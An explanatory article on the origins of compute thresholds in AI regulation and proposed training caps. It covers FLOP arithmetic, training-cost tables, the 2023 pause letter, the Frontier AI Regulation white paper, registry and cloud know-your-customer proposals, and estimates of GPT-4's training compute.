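# How proposals to cap AI training internationally arrived at their FLOP thresholds

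## What training compute is and what a threshold on it does

A compute threshold is a number used in a law, treaty or policy proposal to pick out AI models by the amount of arithmetic that went into training them. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total for its whole training run, and it is so large that people write it as a power of ten. 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as many operations.

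Such thresholds are recent. In March 2023 campaigners called for a pause on AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that OpenAI released that month. By the end of the year, the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, negotiators in the European Union had agreed on safety duties for models above 10^25, and the first draft treaties proposed to ban training above 10^24.

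### A total and a speed

FLOP counts operations, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures how fast a chip or cluster of chips performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares a FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

People often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" are each used for both. A 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, described the American rule as covering models trained on "10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. The rule set a total of 10^26 operations, and no existing machine comes close to performing that many in a second. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, has a peak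 speed of close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the common 16-bit number format, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Performing 10^26 operations in one second would take a hundred billion H100s, while 25,000 of them running at half their peak speed would reach that total in about three months.

The difference also has legal consequences, because the same American order contained a separate reporting rule for computing clusters that was based on speed. Lennart Heim therefore urges writers, in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), to use "FLOP" only for quantities and "FLOP/s" for performance.

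### Two ways to count

For most language models, total training compute can be calculated from the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D). Parameters are the values inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text.

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from what happens to each token. On its way through the model, the token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations; Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, also counts a combined multiply-and-add as two. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two and four make six. For GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens,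 the sum is:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP because it uses the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. It leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, on the grounds that attention typically adds less than 10 percent.

Some newer models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count toward training compute. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts the model's 17-trillion-token training run at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give a total about thirty times too high.

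The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines.

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 percent for language models. In their guide to both methods for outside estimators, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest using 30 percent when no better estimate is available.

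For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose design is public, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a fuller calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40 percent utilisation would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report as usual for leading models. Even when estimators have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) lets developers choose either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent.

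Deciding which operations to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The formula with the factor of six covers pre-training, the long first phase on a large body of text. Developers then improve the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers also takes operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token the model generates in this phase, or ten if a second copy of the model serves as a reference.

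Heim recommends that a legal total count only pre-training compute, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would otherwise have to report each version. The European Commission counts more than pre-training for its most capable category of models. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for safety evaluations and failed experiments. The same model can therefore fall below 10^25 FLOP under Heim's definition but exceed it under the Commission's.

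### What a threshold costs to reach

The second formula lets us convert a number of FLOP into chip time and money. The table below is for H100s with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s running at half that speed, so each performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. The price per chip-hour is either $2, close to what analysts assumed in 2024, or $2.74, the mid-October 2026 level of an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

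| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 560 | 1 (for 23 days) | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| 10^22 | 5,600 | 3 | $11,000 | $15,000 |
| 10^23 | 56,000 | 26 | $110,000 | $150,000 |
| 10^24 | 560,000 | 260 | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |
| 10^25 | 5.6 million | 2,600 | $11 million | $15 million |
| 10^26 | 56 million | 26,000 | $110 million | $150 million |
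| 10^27 | 560 million | 260,000 | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

To put the rows in context, training GPT-3 took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* puts the total at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below PaLM's.

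These costs are rough and cover only chip rental, not salaries, earlier experiments or failed runs. At 30 percent utilisation, every figure for hours and cost rises by two thirds. Rental prices also vary. EconoTimes found a median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same October week, while the cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 on demand since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, 10^24 FLOP costs $2.5 million. Heim expected computing to get cheaper over the years, bringing a fixed threshold within reach of smaller firms. But H100 rents rose about 35 percent after January 2026, according to data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

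The best-known earlier estimate is in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark estimated that 10^25 FLOP would cost $6.9 million and 10^26 would cost $69 million, then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gave $10.4 million and $104 million. These totals nearly match the $2 column above, but only by coincidence. Clark assumed training in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, at 40 percent utilisation. His chips therefore do 60 percent more computation per hour than those in the table, which lowers the cost, but the 1.5 multiplier cancels most of that saving.

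The choice of number format affects how quickly a developer reaches a threshold, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who can train in 8 bits reaches 10^25 operations in half the chip time and for about half the money.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined the two measures by covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation cost more than $100 million. A run just above 10^26 operations would have cost enough to be covered on the table's assumptions at $2 an hour, but not on Clark's assumptions before his allowance.

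### Why regulators count operations at all

Regulators want to identify dangerous capability, and they use compute as a stand-in for it. One advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, because both formulas work with planned quantities, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. Regulators can therefore require precautions during training itself, such as protection against theft.

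Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could use their records to calculate the total compute used to train a model without seeing its design or data. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based formula for regulation partly for this reason. Cost also rises in step with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Heim adds that the measure is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular test, but cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model. A developer could in principle split a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a part below the threshold. For a model ten times over the threshold, this would take more than ten providers with enough chips, and the developer would have to keep all of them from noticing.

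All of this depends on a real but loose link between compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's average error in predicting text. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the arithmetic skills of the GPT-3 family, which were close to nil in the smaller versions and jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some dangerous tools also need very little compute. The same article describes a drug-discovery program that researchers repurposed to search for poisons. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical agents.

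Critics conclude that the measure is unfit for the purpose. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for such metrics as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, acknowledged in the same KSL story that the thresholds do not capture exactly what their supporters want, but defended them as the best thing available. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Heim, who favours thresholds, calls them a first trigger for closer scrutiny and advises against making them the sole basis of regulation.

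Erben and colleagues argue that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers get more of their gains from synthetic data and from letting finished models compute for longer before they answer. They would use a threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using one to track a fixed level of capability, which a cap must do if it is meant to keep all models below some level of danger.

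### The same number as a ban and as a reporting line

Thresholds can have different consequences. Under the 2023 US executive order, developers above the threshold had to report information to the government. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to test it and limit the risks. Other proposals would require a licence. The draft US Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, for example, would have required developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training. The strictest proposals are caps, which would bar anyone from training above the threshold, perhaps with an exception for an international research body.

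The argument for using compute as a first trigger only partly applies to a cap. A reporting rule that catches a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer, and the evaluation that follows can clear the model. A cap that catches a harmless model prevents it from being trained, so nobody learns that it was harmless. Heim makes a similar point when he says he would worry less about compute as the only criterion if the threshold were high and the burden low. Supporters of a cap can answer that evaluation comes too late if the danger arises during training, or if tests miss what a model can do. In those cases, a crude limit set in advance has an advantage over a more precise test after training. How much weight this answer deserves depends on how dangerous one thinks the next generation of models could be, which can't be settled by counting operations.

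Reporting lines and caps also require different ways of choosing the number. Officials setting a reporting line decide which models they want to know about, and can place the line just under or just over the largest existing ones. Officials setting a cap have to judge how much compute makes a model dangerous and then set the cap lower, because a model can improve after training without much further compute. Heim estimates that such improvements are equivalent to multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20. If models became dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, a government that only wanted to know about them could set its reporting line there, but a cap that allowed for a 20-fold improvement would have to be 5 × 10^23, only slightly above the compute used to train GPT-3.

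Errors in the compute count also have different consequences under a reporting rule and a cap. If an estimate is 30 percent too low, a regulator may receive one fewer notification under a reporting rule. Under a cap, the same error determines whether a training run is treated as legal, so a developer near the limit has a strong reason to dispute what counts toward the total.

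## March to September 2023: from "more powerful than GPT-4" to the first proposed numbers

The campaign for a limit on AI training began with a threshold that named a model and gave no number. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

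The letter doesn't define "more powerful". It mentions computing only outside its central demand. It quotes OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and replies that this point has come. It also calls for regulators to track large pools of computing capacity. The letter therefore already treats compute as something to limit, but it ties the pause itself to GPT-4's power.

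*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute first posted on 31 March and said it would keep updating, described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". That is a different test from "more powerful than GPT-4", and the FAQ also took up the objection that nobody knows what the latter phrase means. The institute answered that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above "some threshold", but it didn't suggest one. On the same day, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, told subscribers about a letter advocating a pause on "training large models", without mentioning GPT-4 in that line.

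The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments dated 12 April, says much more about compute but names no threshold either. The institute argued that compute largely tracks both the capabilities and the risks of general-purpose systems, and that governments can monitor it more easily than talent, data or algorithms. It recommended that governments grant access to large amounts of specialised computing power only after a developer has completed a risk assessment. It also wanted chips with built-in software that could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs, but did not specify how large a run would need authorisation. It endorsed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek in which a national agency would decide which systems to oversee, for example those above a certain level of compute.

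One chart in the brief did offer a basis for a number. It used an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI that GPT-4 took about 7,000 percent more compute than GPT-3. Since GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, that puts GPT-4 at roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The institute noted that OpenAI had released no official figures, and it did not propose a limit based on the estimate.

The institute's later statements moved from a pause towards permanent regulation. In May, in *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), it asked governments to license the most powerful systems and to require audits of a developer's safety and security measures before "large training runs". When the six months ran out in September, it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

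### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought six months was far too short. Later in March 2023 he argued in TIME magazine, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), that the world should shut down all large training runs and the chip clusters used for them. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap over the years as training became more efficient. The moratorium was to be "indefinite and worldwide", and he was prepared to see states enforce it by military means. Data Center Dynamics reported this under the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

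Unlike the letter, Yudkowsky's article proposes limiting something a developer can calculate before training starts. It also gives a reason to change the limit. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with half the operations, the limit has to halve to keep that capability out of reach.

But he gave no starting level and no rate of decline. His demand to end all large training runs implies a ceiling below the biggest runs of 2023, though how far below depends on what counts as large. Someone who opposes every large run has less need for an exact limit than someone who wants to allow GPT-4 but stop its successor, though a state that might bomb a data centre over a violation would still need to know what the limit was.

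### "More powerful than GPT-4" as a rule

If a government had adopted the letter's fallback and written "more powerful than GPT-4" into law, a developer planning a training run in the summer of 2023 would have had to know whether the finished model would meet that description. No reliable method existed to predict this.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained why such forecasts fail. Scaling laws poorly predict performance on particular tasks, because performance on some tasks jumps unexpectedly as models grow, and on others it gets worse, sometimes recovering in still larger models. Some researchers consider the jumps an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring, since a score that gives credit for near misses often rises smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones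 that matter, as when a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother score would predict the result of interest. A developer could therefore complete a training run in good faith and discover that it had broken the law only after the model existed and could be stolen or copied.

Even after a model has been trained, it may be unclear whether it is more powerful than GPT-4. It may write better code but translate worse. A law would have to specify the tests, how much each one counts, and how big a lead makes a model "more powerful".

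The institute's alternative wording, "larger than GPT-4", avoids the problem of choosing tests, but a developer would need to know GPT-4's size to apply it. OpenAI had disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the training compute, so rivals could test GPT-4's abilities but had to rely on outside estimates of the scale of its training. Only OpenAI could have applied the threshold with confidence. "Larger" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to parameters or to training compute.

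One advantage of defining a limit by capability rather than by FLOP is that it still applies when training becomes more efficient. If developers find a way to match GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, a fixed FLOP limit no longer covers models that powerful.

The letter's supporters can also reasonably argue that they were writing an appeal and did not need statutory language. The institute said its call addressed "a very small pool of actors", namely the largest developers and their frontier runs. Those companies would surely have known whether they meant their next model to beat GPT-4, and in a doubtful case they could have waited six months. Arguing over a precise number might have used up much of the pause. The institute also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped the proposal would help build the political will for them.

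This defence works for laboratories that were willing to stop, but less well for the rest of what the letter asked. Outsiders can't verify a pause unless they have something to measure. A government moratorium would also bind companies that wanted to carry on, and they would have every reason to argue that their next model was different from GPT-4, not more powerful. The institute turned to compute when critics pressed it on the wording, which suggests that it saw the difficulty too.

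### 10^26 as an example in an appendix

Anderljung and colleagues did offer a figure. Their white paper has 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. One of them, Sara Hooker, criticised compute thresholds a year later as lacking scientific support.

The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a law, and an appendix looks for a better one. One aim was for developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules would cover a planned model, which favours a definition based on the inputs to training rather than the finished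 model's abilities.

The paper said that one simple approach would be to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as having the potential to be dangerous. A little later it used the same figure as the upper limit of a blanket exemption. The first use would bring every foundation model above the figure under the rules. The second would only exempt the models below it, and a regulator could still apply further tests to decide which of the larger models to cover.

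The paper gives mostly familiar reasons for using compute, such as that developers can calculate it before training. It adds that a developer who can pay for such a run can probably also afford to comply with the rules. These reasons don't explain why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than 10^25 or 10^27. A footnote comes closest, putting the cost of such a run at nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone, which fits the paper's aim of sparing small companies and universities. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 of the following year also paired 10^26 operations with $100 million.

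GPT-4 may also have influenced the choice of 10^26, though this is inference. The authors believed that no broadly capable model so far was dangerous in their sense, but that regulators should assume the next generation could be. A threshold based on that belief would be above GPT-4's training compute but low enough for its successors to reach. If GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as the chart in the institute's April brief implies, 10^26 was between four and five times as much. The authors did not make this argument where they introduced the number. They described it as an example and said they had no definite recommendation.

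The duties the paper proposed fall short of a ban. Developers of frontier models would register and report to a regulator, assess a model's risks before releasing it, let outside experts examine it, and monitor for new dangers after release. For enforcement, the paper considered giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations, or requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and possibly one to develop them. A development licence would make it illegal to train such a model without permission. But a developer with permission could use 10^27 FLOP or more, so 10^26 was a regulatory threshold and not a compute cap.

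Anderljung and colleagues thought a fixed number could fail because better algorithms would make models below the line more capable each year. They suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models improve on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Yudkowsky's ceiling would also fall, but he wanted to stop anyone from training models above it, whereas they would have used their threshold to decide which models to inspect.

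The other weakness is that a developer could release an open model trained just below the threshold, and someone else could download it and train it further until the total compute exceeded the limit. The paper proposed light requirements for releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that would mean models from 10^25 or even 10^24 FLOP upwards, though the paper did not give these figures.

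They also discussed definitions that refer to existing models, as the pause letter had done. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator might translate into training with more compute than was used to train any system already in use. That would turn "more powerful than GPT-4" into a count of operations. It would require companies to disclose the compute used to train their released models, and the threshold would rise whenever a company released a model trained with more compute than any before it.

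Another option was to regulate only models likely to exceed the most capable ones already shown to be safe. The paper objected that a new model with a better algorithm may surpass an old one while using less compute and less data. To judge whether that is likely, a regulator would need technical details that companies guard closely. The same objection applies to the letter.

### A registry with GPT-4 as its yardstick

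Six days after the white paper, on 12 July, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called on governments to register the largest generative models, again using GPT-4 as the reference point. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto and an adviser to OpenAI, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the article, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

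They proposed a threshold that would combine size, measured in parameters or training compute, with capabilities, but they did not give a FLOP figure. They wanted the threshold set "near and slightly above" GPT-4's capabilities because GPT-4 had shown such a dramatic shift in what models can do.

To register, developers would only have to tell a government office, in confidence, how large the model was, how and on what data they had trained it, and what they knew it could do. They would keep the model and the training data. But governments would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so business customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues wanted no further safety requirements at this stage. They argued mainly that only the companies knew what they were building, and that governments needed to know this before deciding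 on anything stricter. They also expected a registry to expose developers who tried to avoid it. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a report written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, later developed the idea in more detail.

Defining the threshold by capability causes fewer problems in this proposal than it would in a ban on training, because the prohibition applies to deployment and use. A developer can compare the finished model with GPT-4 before the law requires anything, and can register if in doubt. The wording is still loose, because "near" might include models that only match GPT-4, while "slightly above" excludes them, and the article gives no test for deciding.

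### A threshold for cloud companies

In October 2023, the month in which the US government adopted its own figure of 10^26, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* to place the first duty on the companies that rent out chips. The United States would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are if those customers use very large amounts of compute, just as banks must verify their clients under know-your-customer rules. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar recommendation in its April brief.

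They defined the threshold as a total number of operations, which cloud companies can work out from their billing records. They wanted it to cover the development of high-risk frontier models without affecting other customers. Their executive summary gives no figure but calls for a "dynamic" threshold, which the government would set and regularly reassess in close consultation with industry as training became more efficient and society changed.

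Above the threshold, a cloud company would have to check its customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The government could also order the company to refuse service to particular customers.

Much of the case for this rested on a gap in American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim argued against banning these rentals completely, because a ban would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own capacity. Renting also lets a cloud company cut off a customer at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been exported. They suggested restricting only compute above the threshold, and only for companies on the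 Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. For those companies, the threshold could have worked much like a cap on training with rented American chips, while for everyone else it meant identity checks and records.

Egan and Heim also expected cloud companies to be useful if governments later regulated frontier models by training compute, because a provider could notice when a customer exceeded the threshold. Developers that train in their own data centres have no outside provider, so Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might also have to monitor and record their internal use of compute. They left the details to further research.

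## How outsiders estimated GPT-4's training compute

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's training compute and every detail needed to calculate it, including the model's size, the hardware and the make-up of the dataset. OpenAI had published the compute for GPT-3, but withheld these details for GPT-4, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more only with chosen third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. According to the report, the model first learned to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then went through reinforcement learning based on people's judgements of its answers.

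Outsiders could infer very little from what remained. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), published the same month, tried to estimate the model's size and training data from the scaling results that OpenAI did show. A dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper described a different design as more realistic, with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens.

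### The leak of July 2023

Most people now use figures from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article published on 10 July 2023 in SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter. Patel and Wong wrote that their information came "from many sources". They put the details behind a paywall, but within a day people had copied them to Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin.

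The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised leaked claims that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-3, and that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of around $63 million. The model was reportedly a mixture of experts, with 16 blocks, called experts, of about 111 billion parameters each, and used two of them at a time.

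In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, for a similar total of 1.76 trillion. OpenAI confirmed neither account.

### The calculation from parameters and tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute. A small gating network selects which experts process each token. The other experts perform no multiplications for that token, and the token does not change their parameters in the backward pass.

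Two experts of 111 billion parameters each have 222 billion in total. Every token also passes through shared parts of the model, such as the attention layers. GPT-4 is usually said to have about 280 billion active parameters, which leaves about 58 billion for the shared parts. Adding those to 16 experts gives about 1.83 trillion parameters, which is consistent with the leaked total of 1.8 trillion.

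6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting only the two experts' parameters would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the uncertainty about the shared parts has little effect on the estimate. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than six times too high and above the threshold the United States chose that autumn.

Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* notes that the 13 trillion tokens probably include text that the model was trained on twice. Repeated text still counts in full, since processing it again takes the same amount of computation. The leak also mentioned about 2 trillion further tokens for the part of GPT-4 that handles images. At 280 billion active parameters, these would add 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 15 percent.

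The March guess of 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens implies about 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the same share of parameters is active. The guess was right about the type of model, but the compute it implies is too low by a factor of ten.

### The calculation from chips and days

Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training hardware as 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit format, according to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They also report that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that Nvidia released the H100 that September, so the A100 fits the dates. For the length of the run, SemiAnalysis has given 90 to 100 days. With the midpoint of 95 days and a utilisation of 34 percent, the calculation is:

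25,000 × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the weakest of these inputs. In a later article about clusters of 100,000 H100s, SemiAnalysis put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that total by what 25,000 A100s could do at full speed in 95 days gives 34 percent. Using a utilisation figure derived this way to calculate the total would be circular.

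A safer estimate uses the number of chips and days without that figure. At 30 percent utilization, Sevilla and colleagues' default, the total is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' range of 20 to 60 percent puts it between 1.3 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Other training runs on A100s help narrow down GPT-4's utilisation. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, reached 48 percent utilisation on only 384 chips. Amazon trained its Titan model on 13,760 A100s for 48 days, and the parameter and token counts in Epoch AI's table imply utilisation of about 27 percent. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found utilisation on the same hardware tends to fall as models grow. For 25,000 chips, then, 34 percent is believable and 50 percent would be unusually good.

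The choice of utilisation also explains why another public estimate from that summer was higher. In *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), a blog post of 8 August, Hotz wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s in about 90 days, and put the total at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies nearly 50 percent utilisation.

SemiAnalysis later revised its estimate from 25,000 A100s to about 20,000, running for the same 90 to 100 days. With that many chips, OpenAI would have needed a utilisation of about 42 percent to reach 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

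### Whether the two calculations are independent

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, which is closer than the inputs justify. They match this closely because of the 34 percent utilisation figure. Even though the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the active parameters, tokens and chip-hours for its V3 model, Epoch AI got 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the parameters and tokens and 4.6 × 10^24 from the chip-hours, because it had to assume a utilisation for the second estimate.

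The two estimates use different facts, since someone could know how many chips OpenAI had rented, and for how long, without knowing anything about the model's design. If the leaked parameter count had been wrong by a factor of ten, no plausible utilisation rate would have made the two totals match. Their agreement therefore rules out some careless errors and some clumsy fabrications.

But the inputs reached the public largely through the same newsletter, and possibly from the same people. A source who knew the two formulas and wanted to mislead could have chosen figures that fit together. The leaked cost adds little evidence. Dividing $63 million by 57 million chip-hours gives $1.10 an hour, which is a plausible price for a very large customer, but someone may have calculated the cost by multiplying the chip-hours by that price.

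Ben Cottier's estimate in the Future of Life Institute's April brief is better support. It implied about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and came three months before the leak, so Cottier can't have taken it from the SemiAnalysis article. However, he and SemiAnalysis may both have heard rumours about OpenAI's hardware.

Epoch AI also estimates a model's compute without relying on leaks, by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. For GPT-4 Turbo, the successor that OpenAI released in November 2023, this method gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI found that such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and GPT-4 Turbo may have been smaller than the original GPT-4. The estimate makes 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP unlikely for GPT-4 but is too imprecise to distinguish 1.5 × 10^25 from 3 × 10^25.

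The AI company Inflection provided another clue by saying that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. It had reported using 10^25 FLOP for its previous model, and Epoch AI assumes that the new one, which was better, took at least as much. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection may, however, have based its idea of GPT-4's compute on the leak.

### Epoch AI's estimate and its range

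Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated from the training hardware and the length of the run. The 90 percent confidence interval is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Epoch calls the estimate rough and says it is based on much less information than it has for most other models. It also notes that OpenAI has not verified the figure of 13 trillion tokens.

The central estimate has barely changed since Cottier's in April 2023. Epoch AI still used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a mid-2025 list of large models. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) used Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 as a unit for measuring data centres.

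The stated confidence has varied more. *Compute-intensive models* marks the GPT-4 entry "Speculative", which Epoch AI defines as accurate to within a factor of 30. Taken literally, that would allow anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But the label also covers a model's parameters and dataset, while the confidence interval covers only compute. The mid-2025 list calls the estimate "Low-precision" and reserves "Speculative" for models about which Epoch AI knows even less.

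Any error in the GPT-4 figure also affects estimates for other models. Epoch AI based its estimate for xAI's Grok-2 partly on its own GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's statement that Grok-2 had used more compute than GPT-4. It then used xAI's comparison between Grok-2 and Grok-3 to help estimate Grok-3's compute.

### Where the later thresholds fall

The table shows each threshold as a multiple of GPT-4's training compute, using Epoch AI's central estimate and the two ends of its interval.

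| Threshold (FLOP) | If GPT-4 took 8.2 × 10^24 | If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 | If GPT-4 took 4.4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10^25 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10^26 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

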